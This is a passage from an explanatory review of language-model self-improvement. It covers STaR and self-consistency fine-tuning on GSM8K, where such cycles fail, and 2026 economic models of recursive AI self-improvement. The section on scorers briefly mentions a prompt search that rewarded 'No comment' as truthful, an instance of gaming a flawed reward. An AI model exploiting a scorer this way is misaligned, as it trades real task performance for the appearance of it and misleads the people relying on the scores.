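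Seven months later, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, reported that it worked with the largest PaLM. They took the training questions from GSM8K and five other datasets and ignored the answers. The model wrote 32 chains per question, or about 240,000 for GSM8K. They found the most common answer to each question and kept every chain that reached it, whether or not the answer was correct. They then made four training examples from each chain, varying whether the prompt included exemplars and whether the reply included the reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on them.

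| Way of asking (GSM8K) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars with answers only | 17.9 | 32.2 |
| One chain of thought | 56.5 | 73.5 |
| Vote over sampled chains | 74.4 | 82.1 |

After training, a single chain was nearly as accurate as a vote had been before, so most of the gain from voting was now built into the weights. A vote over five chains was now more accurate than a vote over 32 had been before training. Scores also rose on datasets not used in training, from 35.8% to 39.0% on AQuA's algebra problems and from 72.0% to 81.8% on one test of whether a sentence follows from another.

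Most of the gain depended on including the reasoning in the training data. When Huang and colleagues trained on the voted answers without the chains, the single-chain score rose only to 61.6%. They also used the large model's chains to train smaller models. PaLM with 62 billion weights improved from 29.7% to 57.4%, just above the original 540-billion-weight model's single-chain score.

This is a better counterexample to the narrower claim than any prompt. The weights changed, the model generated the training solutions, and no person graded them. The model also improved on new tasks. People still designed the procedure, supplied most of the questions and wrote the exemplars. When the model wrote its own questions, with ten real ones as a guide, the single-chain score reached 66.2% instead of 73.5%.

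### Where such cycles stop

A cycle like STaR works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2 could not start the cycle even in arithmetic. *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations* (2023) reported the same problem with Huang and colleagues' method on LLaMA-7B. The model did so poorly on the tasks that it first needed training on other step-by-step solutions.

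Zelikman and colleagues' mathematics shows why. Let *r* be a chain the model writes for question *x*, *a* its answer, and *y* the correct answer. To raise the expected number of correct answers, training should move the weights in the direction

Σ E[1(*a* = *y*) ∇ log *p*(*r*, *a* | *x*)]

The sum runs over the questions, E is the average over sampled chains, and ∇ log *p* is the change in weights that makes a chain more likely. The term 1(*a* = *y*) is 0 for a wrong answer, so a question the model never gets right adds nothing to the sum. Hints can help the model answer such questions, but they require the answer key, and on GSM8K they added questions amounting to only 0.5% of the training set.

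The filter also lets bad reasoning through. On a question with two options, random guesses are right half the time, and the model then trains on whatever it wrote before the correct guess. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures to get more variety, more chains reached right answers through faulty reasoning, and the arithmetic scratchpads degenerated into nonsense.

A vote can also select a shared error. If most of the 32 chains misread a question in the same way, the software keeps those chains and discards the correct ones. Huang and colleagues found that wrong majorities on GSM8K tended to be small, so they contributed few chains to the training data. This finding is less reassuring for harder tests, where models often agree on a wrong answer.

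Repetition could make this worse. The best temperature for PaLM's votes rose from 0.7 to 1.2 after training, and Huang and colleagues think this is because its answers had become less varied. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often makes calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, much worse. A model that grew more uniform and more confident without being right more often would be poor at selecting answers for its next round of training. Huang and colleagues report the gain from a single round, so their scores do not show how much a model could improve over repeated rounds without an answer key.

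Researchers have since developed many variants, some of which address these problems. According to *RL-STaR* (2024), V-STaR trains a second model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and B-STaR balances the search for new solutions against the use of known ones. The paper adds that the theoretical reasons why STaR works remain largely unexplored. But Zelikman and colleagues had already treated STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning, so the later dispute over what reinforcement learning adds is also relevant to these cycles.

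### Trial needs a scorer

Every method in this record that improved by trial needed a scorer, meaning some way to tell better results from worse ones. Kojima and colleagues could rank sixteen phrases because MultiArith comes with answers. The scorer also has to be reliable, since a poor one can reward the wrong thing, as when one search rewarded "No comment" for truthfulness. Someone who thinks understanding is essential could say that these methods still need it, but for making the scorer rather than the prompt.

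Some of the improvement has depended on understanding. The people who wrote GSM8K's answers, for example, understood arithmetic. But that is knowledge of the task, and the narrower claim was that the improvement came without knowledge of the network. A person can mark sums without knowing how the pupil's brain works, and the marking does not become harder if that brain becomes more complex.

The objection limits where blind improvement can happen. It is easiest where a program can check an answer in a fraction of a second, and much harder where results take months or good judges disagree, as with the choice of a research direction. A majority vote can replace an answer key only on questions that the model already tends to get right. The counterexample still holds, but mostly in mathematics, programming and other subjects where answers are quick and easy to check.

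### Borrowing from human practice

Long before language models, schoolteachers asked pupils to show their working, juries voted, and textbooks put worked examples before exercises. The people who discovered these prompting methods could draw on those practices, and the models had learned from text by people who worked in the same way. A 4chan player gave this as the reason the method should work.

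So the search was less blind than a list of sixteen phrases makes it look. However, the researchers used knowledge of people to choose what to try, and learned from the scores what worked. Human practice would not have suggested some of the results, such as the near tie between "First," and a full sentence.

Models can also write the worked examples used in prompts. Huang and colleagues had PaLM answer questions after "Let's think step by step", the only human advice on reasoning left in the procedure, and then used its answers as exemplars. Only 43.0% of the answers it wrote this way were correct. With a vote over 40 sampled answers, PaLM still scored 74.2% on GSM8K using these exemplars, compared with 74.4% using the ones Wei and colleagues had written by hand.

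The objection is stronger as a warning about the future. Human practice supplies many ideas, but a system that had passed human ability in some field would have no teachers there to copy. In this record, the techniques that owe least to human habits had mixed results. Rows of dots added a few points. Searching the less likely first tokens nearly doubled PaLM 2-L's score on GSM8K, but it did so by finding solutions written in the ordinary human way.

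### Competence without comprehension

One could also object that knowing how a model behaves counts as understanding it. Wei and colleagues knew that the reasoning must come before the answer, that replacing the reasoning with dots does not help, and that small models do not benefit. Wang and colleagues had a rule about how errors scatter, and it held for models whose internals they had never examined. It seems unfair to say that these researchers improved systems without understanding them.

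That is right, and "without understanding" is too strong a description of the later work. But the reply also removes most of the complexity brake's force. The brake depends on inner complexity, such as the variety of circuits in a brain or the number of weights in a network. Behavioural knowledge can be gained without dealing with that complexity. Testing sixteen phrases takes sixteen runs through the questions whether the model has 1 billion weights or 500 billion, although each run takes more compute on the larger model. If knowing which phrase scores highest counts as enough understanding, the requirement is easy to meet, and there is little reason for it to get harder.

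The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for what he saw as Darwin's central insight, that natural selection produces eyes and wings without any understanding of optics or flight. The phrase can apply to the model that solves a problem or to whoever improves the model. Whether text-davinci-002 understands the problem about Megan's candy has no bearing on whether Kojima and colleagues understood the model.

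The phrase "improvement without understanding" best fits the software that runs a prompt search, which counts right answers and keeps the highest-scoring prompts, much as natural selection keeps whatever survives. It fits the language model that proposes new prompts less well, because that model has learned from billions of sentences by people who understood something. GEPA's proposer even writes a diagnosis of each failure. The phrase fits the AI Dungeon players least, because they understood arithmetic and conversation, just not the network.

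### Whether undirected search was slow

The first version of Wei and colleagues' paper on chain of thought appeared twenty months after the GPT-3 paper. If blind search takes that long to establish such a simple method, it may be a poor way to find subtler ones.

For most of that time, though, hardly anyone was trying out prompts, and automatic search has since made trying them much faster. Waiting for a theory would have taken longer in this case, and waiting for a mechanistic account of text-davinci-002 would have taken even longer.

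Understanding might still have saved time if someone had applied it early, but the record doesn't show how much faster progress would have been with both trial and theory.

### The speed of feedback in 2026

Capabilities can improve without anyone understanding why, but how fast they can do so is a separate question that researchers have begun to study. The term "self-improvement" confuses the discussion because it has several meanings. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, notes that people use it both for a model revising an answer on the spot and for training cycles such as STaR. Others use it for AI systems that do the research used to build their successors.

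Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the last of these. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training compute. Higher efficiency can make further improvements harder or easier to find. It also produces more capable AI, *C*, which then helps with the research. Writing *Ȧ* for the rate at which *A* improves, they say that progress accelerates by itself when

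ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. Suppose the first term is 0.3, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by 0.8%. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so efficiency keeps improving but its growth rate falls. If the 0.8 were 1.6, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise, even with no additional researchers or chips.

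Something like the complexity brake survives in the first term. Economists have found this term to be well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which means that steady progress takes more and more research. Studies of AI algorithms also put it below the threshold when they leave out the help that AI gives. The formula has no term for understanding. A lack of understanding could slow progress by lowering one of the elasticities, but so could a shortage of chips.

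Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. From reports of how much AI tools help engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% a point would multiply productivity by about 2.4, and 15% by about 4. They conclude that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

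The 9% is a rough estimate. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That is consistent with a loop below the threshold, but also with a smaller speed-up that is still growing.

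Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. If AI improves only one part of the research, the other parts come to limit progress. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can make only one more efficient. Cutting that stage's cost to almost nothing nearly halves the total, and then the gains stop. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are inexpensive to check, as in elicitation, which includes the prompt searches in this record. Improvement by trial could therefore be very fast for prompts and harnesses, while overall progress is held back by the choice of a new network design, which is slow and expensive to test.

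Other models allow for faster progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the revenue from more capable AI, which funds further research. In a simple simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. The simulation assumes full automation, so it does not predict when or whether that will happen. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a threshold like the reproduction number of an epidemic, and points out that a self-improvement loop can cross it before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast below the threshold, for example because companies are buying more chips.

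Better data could narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They found no public figures for how much computing the companies use to run AI systems as researchers.
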